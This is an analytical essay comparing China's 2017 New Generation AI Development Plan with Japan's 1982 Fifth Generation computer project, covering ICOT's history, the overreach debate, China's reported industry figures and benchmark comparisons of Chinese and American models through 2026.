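# China's 2017 AI Development Plan and Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project: How the Comparison Has Held Up

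## The Two Programmes and the Origin of the Comparison

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Its main goal was to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan reminded some Western observers of Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year state programme that began in 1982 and aimed to build computers able to reason, converse and draw on stored knowledge. The Japanese project alarmed the United States and Europe, which started their own programmes in response, but it ended without producing the machines its founders had described. The comparison raised the questions of whether China's 2030 goal was a repeat of that project and whether Western fear of it was a repeat of the 1980s.

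### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The name "Fifth Generation" comes from sorting computers into generations by their components, first vacuum tubes, then transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. Japan's planners wanted the fifth generation to change what computers did and how they were organised, with many processors working on a problem at once.

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which had guided much of Japan's post-war industrial growth, launched and funded the project. Planning began in 1979 at the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit backed by government and industry. Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo chaired the main committee, whose members came from universities, state laboratories and big electronics firms, including Hitachi, Fujitsu and Toshiba. A bank and a shipbuilder also sent people.

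The committee explained its reasons in JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers* (1981). It wrote that Japan had become an economic power and so "no longer need chase the more developed countries"; it should lead in research and take on the duties that came with its wealth. Foreign critics had accused Japan of living off other countries' ideas, and an original project with openly published results would answer them. The committee also said frankly that technical leadership would give Japan bargaining power. It had domestic motives too, because productivity in farming, fishing, distribution and public services lagged behind manufacturing, the country had little land or oil, and its population was ageing fast.

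The Fifth Generation project aimed for many of the abilities now expected of chatbots. Users were to speak to the machines in everyday language and show them pictures and documents. The machines were to hold specialist knowledge, learn, make associations, draw inferences, translate between languages and write their own programs from a plain description of the task.

In the early 1980s, the usual way to make a computer behave like a specialist was to build an expert system. Engineers interviewed doctors, for example, wrote down the doctors' knowledge as rules ("if the patient has these symptoms, consider this disease"), and had a program apply the rules to new cases. The Fifth Generation planners chose logic programming as a general foundation for this kind of software.

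In logic programming, a programmer supplies facts and rules, and the computer runs the program by proving statements from them. Suppose the facts are that Hana is a parent of Ken and Ken is a parent of Yuki, and the rule is that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. If a user asks for Yuki's grandparent, the computer uses the rule to split the question in two. It looks up Yuki's parent, Ken, then looks up Ken's parent and returns Hana.

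Logic programming was attractive partly because it allowed parallelism. When several rules might apply, or a question splits into independent parts, different processors can work on them at the same time. Robert Kowalski, a British-based logician and one of the field's founders, stressed this in his 1984 essay *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*. He added that logic could be used for databases and software specification as well as AI, so one formalism might unite several branches of computing.

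The choice of logic programming was awkward for a project meant to prove Japanese originality, because the field and its best-known language, Prolog, came from Marseille, Edinburgh and London. American AI researchers mostly used LISP, and a history of the project from San José State University presents the choice of Prolog as a departure from American practice. But some Japanese academics complained at the time that the project relied too much on Western science.

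To run the work, MITI and the computer firms set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo in 1982. The firms lent it engineers, about 40 people at the start, under the direction of Kazuhiro Fuchi, who had led the planning committee's work on basic theory. The schedule had three stages:

- three years of initial research;
- four years to build the subsystems;
- three years to assemble a working prototype.

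ICOT measured speed in logical inferences per second, where an inference is one step of the kind in the grandparent example. A typical workstation of the time ran at about 100,000. The target for the prototype was 100 million to 1 billion, or 1,000 to 10,000 times as many.

Published budgets for the Fifth Generation project range from about $400 million to $850 million, and they do not all measure the same thing. The highest figures date from the early plans and seem to include money that the planners hoped companies would add to the state's. Actual spending was a little under ¥57 billion, including a follow-on phase that lasted until 1994. That is about $230 million at the 1982 exchange rate and about $450 million at the 1992 rate, so the choice of year explains much of the disagreement at the lower end. MITI funded the research, and the companies mainly contributed staff, whose monetary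 value is harder to estimate.

The project was modest by any of these figures. IBM alone spent about $1.5 billion on research and development in 1982, several times the project's total cost.

### China's 2017 plan

China's plan also grew out of a wish to stop following. The State Council wrote of building a "first-mover advantage" in AI and, like the Japanese committee 36 years earlier, offered the technology as a remedy for an ageing population. A more immediate spur was the March 2016 victory of AlphaGo, a program from the British laboratory Google DeepMind, over Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), a University of Oxford study, reports that two professors who advised on the plan called this a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials.

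AlphaGo depended on deep learning, as did most of the progress that had caught Beijing's attention. In deep learning, engineers train a network on examples instead of writing down an expert's rules. The network has many layers of simple units, joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers measure how far its answers are from the correct ones and adjust the weights to reduce the error. After a very large number of corrections, the network can handle cases that were not among the examples. What it has learned is stored in the weights, and its builders often cannot translate it into rules.

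The State Council set out three steps, each with a deadline and minimum output figures for two groups of firms. The table follows DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

| Deadline | Where China was to stand | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the world's leaders in technology and applications | RMB 150 billion | RMB 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications ahead of the world | RMB 400 billion | RMB 5 trillion |
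| 2030 | The world's main AI innovation centre | RMB 1 trillion | RMB 10 trillion |

These are targets for what industry would produce, not amounts the State Council promised to spend. RMB 1 trillion was about $150 billion at the time.

*Beijing’s AI Strategy*, which Laskai wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations a month after the plan came out, put China's AI industry at about RMB 10 billion. To reach RMB 1 trillion in 2030, the industry had to grow a hundredfold in 13 years, or a little over 42% a year. Ding used a market-research estimate that implies a base nearer RMB 15 billion, which lowers the rate to about 38%.

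The average hides a sharp slowdown after 2020. Output had to grow fifteenfold from RMB 10 billion by 2020, or almost 150% a year, but the later targets require only about 22% a year to 2025 and 20% a year to 2030. The growth rate for the first three years is also the least reliable, because the starting figure and the target may not count the same firms. Ding warned that the State Council may have used a different estimate of the industry's size. He also found the border between "core" and "related" industries blurred. Roughly, core firms make general-purpose AI technology, while related firms build it into products such as cars and robots. A broad definition of "core" would make the first target much easier to hit.

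The plan's qualitative goals are even looser. The State Council set no test for whether China had drawn level with the world's leaders in AI or become the main innovation centre. ICOT's engineers, by contrast, had to build a machine that reached a specified speed.

China also spread its effort across many organisations and techniques. The plan's research priorities include big data, swarm intelligence, brain-inspired computing and autonomous systems, and it states as a principle that companies should take the lead in choosing technical routes. Many companies had already done so. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) points out that Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. Some local governments had also moved early, and Ding notes that the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan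 appeared. He rejected the idea that the plan was either the start of China's AI policy or a set of orders from the top for everyone else to carry out.

Laskai was more sceptical. He found few concrete steps in the text and read it partly as a bid by the Ministry of Science and Technology to regain control of a field that other agencies and companies were already running. He expected the more spectacular goals to be dropped, but thought the plan might still succeed because it signalled to officials across the country that AI was a priority and committed resources to spreading it. On that view the plan is mostly a signal, and its failure is harder to define than that of a project to build a computer.

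The State Council conceded that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms and trailed in high-end chips.

### Who made the comparison

The earliest explicit comparison of the two programmes appears to be a blog post of 3 September 2018, *A.I. parity with the West in 2020*. The post began with a column in the journal *Natural Language Engineering* by Kenneth Church, a computational linguist who had recently joined the Chinese search company Baidu. Church wrote that China meant to draw level with the West in 2020, make its big advances by 2025 and be "the envy of the world" by 2030. The quoted phrase is looser than the plan's own wording. He cited China's high-speed railways as an ambitious state plan that had worked, and he expected impressive results from this one as well.

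The blogger thought the milestones sounded familiar and compared them with a 1983 passage in which the computer scientist Ehud Shapiro described ICOT's "revolutionary ten-year plan" after a visit to Tokyo. The argument rests on the similarity between the two passages, which both describe a government that wants to lead in computing by a set date. The blogger does not compare budgets, techniques or institutions.

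The author was very probably Bob Carpenter, writing on the blog of the Columbia University statistician Andrew Gelman, though a repost of the piece carries no byline. The writer warns readers that the post "isn't by Andrew" and mentions a doctoral thesis from about 1989, partly on logic programming, and a first book in 1992. Carpenter's *CV* lists a doctorate from Edinburgh in 1989 and a position in Columbia's statistics department from 2011 to 2020, and his book *The logic of typed feature structures* (1992) deals in part with logic programs.

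If the attribution is right, the comparison came from someone in the field who had watched logic programming, the Japanese project's chosen technique, decline. The writer recalls that it was "pretty much dead" by the time the book appeared. Around 1990 a reviewer for the US National Science Foundation had turned down the writer's first grant proposal as "too European". This is good testimony about how quickly a research programme can lose its following, but it is of little use for judging China, whose companies were relying on a different technique that was already used in products on sale.

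Direct comparisons of the two programmes remain few and short. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, whose 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* warned Americans about the project, returned to the subject in a 2020 essay. Far more writers have compared 1980s Japan with today's China more broadly, covering trade, factories, industrial policy and national decline. *China Won't Win the Race for AI Dominance* (2020), by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, opens with American fears of Japanese computers in 1988. Later examples include Pethokoukis's *Learning the right lessons from the 1980s Japan panic* (2025) and *What the 1980s 'Japan Panic' Tells Us About Today's 'China Threat'* (*The Diplomat*, 2026).

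This broader literature is useful background, but it cannot replace a comparison of the two programmes. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), for instance, likens China's technology drive to Japan's in the late 1980s and early 1990s because both countries hoped that new technology would make up for weak demand at home. Japan found this far harder than it had expected. Even if the argument is right about China's economy, it does not establish whether Chinese laboratories would build leading AI systems.

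### Two claims in one comparison

People who compare China's plan to the Fifth Generation project may mean that China would overreach, setting itself a goal that its chosen technique, money and institutions could not deliver in the time allowed. They may instead mean that Western alarm would again go beyond the evidence available at the time about the rival's abilities or aims, which is mostly a claim about China's observers.

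Either claim can be true without the other. If China is a close second to the United States in 2030, it will have missed its headline goal, as the overreach claim predicts, but a government that had worried about Chinese AI in weapons or surveillance could still have been right to do so. If China's AI firms pass RMB 1 trillion in output by selling software to hospitals and factories, the industrial target will have been within reach, but a commentator who had forecast Chinese domination because of that target will still have been wrong.

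Writers on 1980s Japan already acknowledge that China is a different case. The Mercatus Center's *‘Japan Inc.’ and Other Tales of Industrial Policy Apocalypse* treats the panic over Japan as a lesson for the present, but grants that China's military ambitions and human rights abuses make it a far more serious threat to American interests than Japan ever was.

The failure of Japan's project does not prove that the fear of it was foolish, because nobody in 1983 could know how the project would end. People could know that ICOT was small, that it meant to publish its results and that it had no plans to sell a product. If the alarm was excessive, those facts made it so, and it would have been excessive even if the machines had worked.

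## Overreach: Why Japan's Project Fell Short and Whether the Reasons Apply to China

Overreach is a fault in a project's goal, and a state research project can disappoint people without it. The project may earn no money because nobody planned a product. Its engineers may back a technique that loses to a rival technique, which can happen to a modest project as easily as to a grand one. Or journalists and competitors may have made promises on its behalf.

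Commercial failure is the easiest criticism of Japan's project to set aside. Fuchi told the American magazine Creative Computing (1984) that a country does not need a national project to get short-term benefits, because individual companies can handle those.

The grand goals are harder to excuse because, although foreign writers exaggerated them, the idea of machines that would converse, interpret pictures and learn came from the Japanese committee's own report. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, recalls reading out to the project's evaluators a more modest goal he had noted on his visit ten years earlier, which was to build systems "suitable for the major computer applications of the next decade". The project missed that goal too, since the major applications of the 1990s ran on ordinary personal computers and workstations.

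### What ICOT built

ICOT began with a workstation for writing logic programs, the personal sequential inference machine. In 1983 its designers, including Nishikawa and Yokota, estimated that it would perform 20,000 to 30,000 inferences per second.

The researchers then found that Prolog's way of searching for answers was awkward to combine with many processors working at once. When several rules might answer a question, Prolog tries them in order and backs up whenever one leads nowhere. Suppose it is looking for a grandparent of Yuki, whose parents are Ken and Emi, and the computer has no record of Ken's parents. Prolog tries Ken, finds nothing further, then backs up and tries Emi. ICOT designed a new language, KL1, in which each rule carries a short test called a guard. The computer commits to the first rule whose guard succeeds and drops the alternatives. A KL1 program that had committed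 to Ken would fail unless the programmer had written out the search by hand.

Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's research leaders, called the design behind KL1 the project's most important achievement in an account reprinted in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993). But in *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond*, Körner, Leuschel and colleagues (2022) think that ICOT gave up an essential part of Prolog's elegance and usefulness, and arguably some of its own influence, when it dropped automatic search.

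KL1 ran on parallel inference machines, which ICOT built in several designs. *What is PIM?*, an ICOT fact sheet, gives 300,000 to 600,000 steps per second for one processor on a simple list-joining test, and about 250 million for a machine with 512 processors. *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993) gives a measured speed of 150 million. Multiplying the single-processor range by 512 gives 154 million to 307 million, so the two figures are roughly consistent. Both are in the lower part of the planned range of 100 million to 1 billion.

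The team planned a prototype with a thousand processors, but according to Hwang (1992), in *제 5세대 컴퓨터 硏究의 功過* (roughly, "The merits and faults of fifth-generation computer research"), the system it finally showed had 256. ICOT's own *Achievements of the FGCS Project* gives "about 1,000 processors in total". The work also took eleven years instead of ten, because the managers added a year for evaluation and improvements.

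ICOT also wrote an operating system for the hardware, PIMOS, and trial programs for chip design, legal reasoning, genetic analysis, language processing and mathematical proof. Feigenbaum and Shrobe found that these applications remained demonstrations. The computer makers had hoped for programs their customers would want, and they lost interest.

ICOT therefore reached the low end of its speed target but still had no machine that could hold a conversation. Hwang relays a contemporary report that lists the thinking machine, natural-language programming and pattern recognition among the failures. The project's weakest assumption was that fast inference would lead to intelligence. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes logical inference over stored knowledge as the "kernel function" of future computing. If that had been right, making inference a thousand times faster would have brought ICOT most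 of the way to an intelligent machine.

### Why it fell short

In July 2020 the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily* printed an essay by Feigenbaum and McCorduck to accompany a new Chinese edition of their 1983 book. They had once been the project's best-known admirers, and in the essay they explained what had gone wrong with it.

Feigenbaum and his coauthor's main complaint about the software is that it contained too little knowledge. They say ICOT's managers concentrated on the logic language Prolog, which they consider too rigid for describing complicated things in the real world, and neglected the harder problem of getting knowledge into the machine. This criticism deserves some caution, because Feigenbaum was a founder of expert systems and is in effect saying that Japan should have followed his school. Expert systems also had problems. In material that Kahaner reprints, Yuji Yamadori of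 JIPDEC recalls doubts about whether AI could spread further in Japanese companies, because nobody had settled on a reliable way to develop it. More knowledge would probably have given ICOT better demonstrations, but it seems very unlikely to have given Japan the machines described in the 1981 report.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck also say that parallel processing brought far less speed than ICOT had expected. The processors had to keep stopping to exchange intermediate results, so a hoped-for tenfold gain shrank to twofold or less. Meanwhile, ordinary chips kept getting faster and cheaper through the 1980s and 1990s. Planners in both Japan and the United States had expected this improvement, known as Moore's law, to slow and stop, which would have made parallel machines the only way to keep making computers faster.

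Suppose ordinary chips double in speed every two years, so that after *t* years they are 2^(t/2) times as fast as at the start. A special machine with a twofold advantage loses it in two years, and one with a tenfold advantage loses it in about 6.6 years. A machine designed at the start of a ten-year project would need a 32-fold advantage to match ordinary machines at the end.

The example assumes that the special machine never improves, but ICOT's did. Furukawa reported that the speed of a single processor on sequential work quadrupled every three years. However, Stickel (1992), an American expert on automated proof who had spent nine months at ICOT, explained in *Report on ICOT* that the maker of a specialised processor must recover its costs from a small market, while mass sales of general-purpose chips pay for the next improvement. He attributed the machines' lack of commercial appeal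 directly to the choice of special processors. ICOT later moved KL1 to ordinary Unix computers. *KLIC version 1*, which describes the resulting software, notes that KL1 programs had previously run efficiently only on special hardware.

Stickel's report also includes a result that does not fit the twofold figure. One of ICOT's theorem provers solved an open problem in mathematics in three hours on 256 processors. He estimated that a single processor of the same power would have needed a month, or about 720 hours, so the speed-up was around 240-fold. If processor speed doubles every two years, a single processor would take almost 16 years to close that gap.

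The kind of problem probably explains the difference. This prover split a proof into separate cases, which the processors could work on largely independently. A second ICOT prover, built for problems that are harder to divide, got very poor speed-ups at first and did well only after a lot of experimenting. Feigenbaum and McCorduck's figure therefore cannot be true of every program, but it may well be true of the ones they had in mind, in which processors constantly needed each other's results.

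Finally, Feigenbaum and McCorduck attribute part of the shortfall to the computer firms, which cared more about their next products than about long-term research and didn't send their best engineers to the project. The firms were used to national projects in which companies shared out all the money, and they disliked one run from a government laboratory. Feigenbaum and McCorduck still praise MITI for funding the work for twelve years.

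A June 1992 *New York Times* story, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, was more critical of that patience. According to the story, Japan's ability to stay the course had become a liability because the path that seemed sensible in 1982 was at odds with the industry's direction by 1992. MITI changed direction only when the project was ending. Its next ten-year programme, as Hwang describes it, included a neural computer with a million artificial neurons.

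Japan's project both overreached and bet on the wrong technology. The choice of logic programming and special hardware explains why so few people used what ICOT built. But the goal, a machine that could hold a conversation, was out of reach with any approach then available. If MITI had chosen neural networks in 1982, with the same money and the chips of the day, it would almost certainly still not have had such a machine by 1992.

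### The case for the project

Some historians think "failure" is the wrong word. In a 2019 article, Colin Garvey describes the Fifth Generation project as the first large national AI programme free of both military influence and the profit motive. He says it was open, international and meant to produce public goods, and ICOT did give its software away. Körner and colleagues credit the project with results in parallel machines, databases and automated reasoning, and above all with speeding up research elsewhere, though researchers in other countries did most of the work on running Prolog itself in parallel.

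ICOT also trained people. Hwang counts 184 scientists and engineers, all under 35, who came from the computer firms and took their experience back. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the number at around 100, while Feigenbaum and McCorduck speak of hundreds. They add that the firms drew on this experience decades later, when they succeeded with massively parallel computers.

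Much of the early praise came from researchers who had worked with ICOT. Uchida and Fuchi, who organised the 1992 evaluation workshop, explain in *Preface* that they asked ICOT's foreign collaborators for their opinions. Shapiro, one of those collaborators, joked that the event resembled "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, as one logic programmer after another stood up and asked for ICOT to continue, but he thought the speakers might be right. Most of them nonetheless considered the hardware less important in the long run than the software, and some called the heavy spending on hardware a mistake.

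All this is a good answer to anyone who says that Japan wasted its money, but the project still missed its original goal. Stickel remarked that ICOT had failed to solve "the AI problem", but that nobody else had solved it either. This is fair to the researchers, but rather damning for the planners, who had scheduled a solution within ten years.

### From Japan to China

To get from this history to a forecast about China's 2030 goal, one needs reasons for failure that both countries share. Those who make the comparison rely, openly or not, on some mixture of three:

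- the state commits itself to one technique;
- the state directs the work;
- a country can plan its way to catching up, but not to innovation at the frontier.

The criticism that a project relied on a single technique applies well to ICOT but poorly to the 2017 plan. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Elsa Kania found that the plan included everything from human-machine hybrids to quantum-accelerated machine learning. Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thought it looked like a list for Santa and emphatically not like a moonshot, since the Moon programme had one clear objective. He meant this as criticism, because he saw little in the plan about how to reach its goals except by spending money. But because the plan covers nearly every technique, it is unlikely to fail just because one of them does.

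Companies can still crowd into one technique, whatever a plan lists. In a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article, Frey and a co-author warned that abundant data might lead China into the wrong sort of AI, much as cheap oil had helped petrol cars beat electric ones. They expected data-intensive deep learning to run into diminishing returns, and perhaps another collapse in funding. But this differs from Japan's case because American companies had also bet on deep learning, and they would have been set back too if it had stalled. ICOT had taken a different path from most of the computer industry, so its mistake hurt mainly Japan.

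### Central direction or a signal

The 2017 plan set up no central laboratory like ICOT, and its first foreign readers disagreed about how much direction it contained.

Matt Sheehan, in *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), compared the plan with the high-speed railways that had impressed Church. Central officials designed that network and state-owned companies largely carried it out, laying 13,670 miles of track in a decade for around $360 billion. The AI plan also began with an ambitious target from the top, but Sheehan argued that private companies would be the main force behind it. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, writing with Creemers and colleagues, agreed that government scientists were unlikely to lead, because companies held the data and could pay for the best people. Triolo and Webster expected China to be among the world's leaders in several applications by 2030,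 but suspected that the plan might not be the reason.

Kania saw more substance in the plan, citing its extensive and detailed agenda, sustained focus and significant funding. Creemers also warned against dismissing the document as paperwork, since officials had spent real political capital on it. Laskai read the plan as a signal but also called it old-school central planning. He worried that a new office in the Ministry of Science and Technology would add a layer of bureaucracy, and noted that the ministry's top officials had interfered in research funding before to meet short-term political aims.

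These readings conflict less than they seem to. A signal from Beijing can prompt a great deal of spending without officials choosing the algorithms. Japan's plan was partly a signal too. Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* rates the drafting of the plan as its most valuable part, because it gathered the best information available, built a consensus and spread the result through Japanese industry. But companies responded differently in the two countries. Japan's computer makers sent some engineers to Tokyo and carried on with their own products. China's technology companies, which had started before the plan, were hiring researchers away from universities that could not match their pay. In China, the staffing problem that hurt ICOT would mostly hurt the state's own laboratories.

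### Catching up and inventing

The claim that planning cannot produce frontier innovation is the most serious of the three, because it does not depend on the details of either programme. Frey and his co-author thought China looked less likely to overtake the United States in AI than Japan had looked in computing in the 1980s. They argued that a state can organise copying when its country is behind, because the goal is already known, but that nobody can schedule discoveries. In their view, discoveries come from many people trying different things and exchanging ideas, which censorship and pressure to conform discourage, and Japan had failed to overtake the United States even without those handicaps.

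Some of their evidence was weaker than their argument. They observed that none of the 100 most cited patents since 2003 came from China, but patents take years to collect citations, so a newcomer's patents would be slow to reach that list. They dismissed Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu as copies of American companies. They also argued that the next advances would have to come from learning with less data. Language models then improved largely through more data and computing power, which is closer to the kind of effort a country can organise.

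ICOT is also a poor example for this view, because its researchers did not fail for lack of originality. KL1 and its operating system were new, and foreign specialists admired them, but most of the industry had no use for them.

Three weeks after Frey's article, Feigenbaum and McCorduck drew the opposite conclusion about China. They accepted that Chinese applications still rested on Western basic research, but thought it absurd to assume that this would continue. They expected China to make a huge effort to innovate instead of copying. They noted that Chinese investors had supplied 48% of the world's venture capital for AI in 2017, overtaking the United States for the first time. They answered Western investors who found the system wasteful by citing Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, who argued that overspending in the short run can be right if the long-run prospects are bright enough.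 Their essay was written for Chinese readers of a new edition and contains more about money and determination than about discoveries, but its forecast has held up better than Frey's.

By 2025 Frey had partly changed his view. In *How America outcompeted Japan* (2025) he still argues that China's system suits catching up. Beijing can reward local officials for exports or new railways, which are easy to count, but at the frontier officials can meet a patent target without producing anything new. He also thinks that China has become more centralised just when it needed more local experiment. Yet he now lists AI, electric cars and solar power among China's best-performing sectors, and attributes their success to fierce competition. "China is not Japan", he writes, because its market is larger and its state support heavier. He does not repeat his forecast that China was a weaker challenger than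 Japan. Most of his advice is for Washington, which he urges to keep its own markets competitive.

If Chinese AI is strong because companies compete, a general rule about the limits of planning has little bearing on it. The rule would be more relevant if Beijing took closer control, and Frey lists signs of that, including state shareholdings in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

Jiang Mianheng's *记录人工智能发展中的一段重要历史* (roughly, "Recording an important period in the development of AI"), published a week after Feigenbaum and McCorduck's essay, asks why Japan's project faded in the early 1990s and why the United States still led in every area of AI when the field revived twenty years later. Jiang, one of the translators of their book, had asked Feigenbaum about Japan in person in 2018 and was told only that the factors were complex. He suggests that the book overlooked financial markets. America had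 venture capital and Nasdaq, and China had opened a technology board in Shanghai in 2019, though he wondered whether the new money was creating a bubble.

Jiang was most worried about chips, where China still depended on foreign technology and manufacturing equipment. But he thought Moore's law was reaching its physical limits, which would give China time to catch up. Around 1980, Japanese and American planners had also counted on such a slowdown, but it did not come for more than twenty years.

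## China's Record Against the Plan's Targets

By December 2026, the plan was more than nine years old and two of its three deadlines had passed. China's core AI industry was already larger than the plan's 2030 target, by the government's count. China's best models still trailed the best American ones by several months.

### The size of the industry

Most official figures come from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and a research institute under it, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The ministry is also responsible for promoting the industry, so it has some reason to favor high figures.

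| Period | Reported size (RMB) | Who counted | Target for that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | 51 billion | MIIT | none |
| 2020 | 303 billion | CAICT | 150 billion |
| June 2022 | over 400 billion | MIIT | none |
| 2024 | over 900 billion | CAICT | none |
| 2025 | over 1.2 trillion | MIIT and CAICT | 400 billion |

The minister, Li Lecheng, announced the 2025 total in March 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). By that figure, China passed the 2030 target of RMB 1 trillion five years early. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026), the latest statement, repeats the figure on 2 December 2026, so it may leave out any growth during 2026.

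The rows of the table do not form a single series. A vice-minister gave the 2019 figure of RMB 51 billion, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). A few months later, Xinhua reported, CAICT put growth in 2020 at 15.1%. That implies about RMB 263 billion for 2019, five times the ministry's number. CAICT's figure was for the "AI industry" rather than the "core" AI industry, and probably included more companies. By CAICT's count, China's 2020 output was twice the target, but by the ministry's count, output would have had to triple in a year to meet it.

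China officially met the 2025 target by June 2022, when the minister at the time announced a core industry of more than RMB 400 billion, according to Global Times' *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan* (2022). That is almost eight times the ministry's figure for the end of 2019. Over the same two and a half years, the number of companies rose only from about 2,600 to about 3,000, so the average company would have had to grow nearly sevenfold. It is much more likely that the ministry had started to count more kinds of business. Its company counts are also inconsistent. Xinhua's *China home to over 5,000 AI companies* (2025) reported that the ministry put the number five years earlier at just over 1,400, far below the 2,600 it had announced for 2019.

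Recent figures also disagree. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (2025) values the capital's core AI industries at nearly RMB 350 billion in 2024, half the national total, which implies a total of about 700 billion rather than 900 billion. A forecast carried by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) has the core industry passing RMB 1.2 trillion only in 2026, after growth of nearly 30%. That would put 2025 at around RMB 930 billion, just short of the 2030 target. According to Ma (2026), in *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*, a second institute affiliated with MIIT puts 2025 revenue in the "AI core sector" at RMB 4.77 trillion. This is four times CAICT's total and close to the RMB 5 trillion the State Council wanted from the related industries by that year.

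CAICT's breakdown of the 2025 total explains some of the confusion. Applications made up 55%, foundations such as computing infrastructure 38%, and models and frameworks 7%, according to China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026). The models at the centre of the international rivalry and the frameworks for building them therefore brought in only about RMB 84 billion. TechNode (2025) reported that applications grew in 2024 because of AI-powered smartphones, computers and connected cars. The 2017 plan seems to place many such products among the related industries.

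Even without applications, the industry comes to about RMB 540 billion in 2025. That exceeds the year's target, and the industry would need to grow only 13% a year to reach RMB 1 trillion by 2030. This is a strict test, because some application companies surely belong in the core.

However, the definitions behind these totals may also be too broad. Zhu, Geng and He (2026), in *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry*, point out that AI has no universally accepted definition. Geng works at the research institute of China's statistics bureau. The three propose counting whole sectors, including chip manufacturing, and then searching other companies' business descriptions for 110 keywords, such as "computer", "database" and "blockchain", with government departments confirming the matches. CAICT has led the drafting of two standards for defining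 the sector and identifying AI companies, which should make future totals easier to compare but will not correct earlier ones.

The prediction that China would overreach looks wrong for industry size, even after a generous allowance for shifting definitions. But output is a weak measure of leadership. The total can include the full price of a phone with only a few AI features, but a powerful model that its developer gives away adds nothing directly. The target is also a fixed sum, so China could reach it while falling further behind a faster-growing American industry.

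### The gap between Chinese and American models

As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind the strongest American models.

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score for each model. In its data, which run to December 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four months to 14. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, scored 145, about the same as OpenAI's o4-mini had scored in April. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the same month as Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 154.

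The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, reached a similar result with different tests. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek, on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, its staff borrowed a method from exam design. They gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumed that the model solves the task with probability

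p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a better chance of solving an easier one. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, weighting the five fields equally. On the final scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. CAISI judged the Chinese model roughly level with GPT-5, an OpenAI model then about eight months old.

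On the tests DeepSeek chose, the lag appeared to be only two months. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because its staff chose the tests before seeing the results and included two with non-public tasks, which are harder for a developer to prepare a model for. But CAISI is not neutral. Its parent agency, NIST, describes it as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI. Still, CAISI reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

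The gap looks much smaller in percentage terms. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called it "effectively closed", with an American lead of 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a 6% gap in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3% by October.

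A 3% gap is compatible with an eight-month lag because the percentage depends on how hard the test is, and it shrinks when both models get nearly everything right. On one of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, GPT-5.5 scored 100% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 97%. On a test of moving software from one programming language to another, they scored 78% and 44%. A narrowing gap within one series, like Bloomberg Intelligence's, is still decent evidence that Chinese models were catching up in mid-2026. That progress may not have lasted. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months.

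Even a lag in months depends on how one chooses the American point of comparison, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. If a Chinese model scores 100 in December, and American models scored 95 in March and 105 in July, the lag is nine months behind the March model or five behind the July model. A smooth line through the American scores, of the kind CAISI fits, gives about seven. Differences of a month or two between estimates therefore mean little.

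The gap also varies by subject. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that required turning software flaws into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 averaged 32.2%, according to The Decoder. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 tasks and Kimi K3 in none. CAISI called the comparison preliminary because it used one benchmark.

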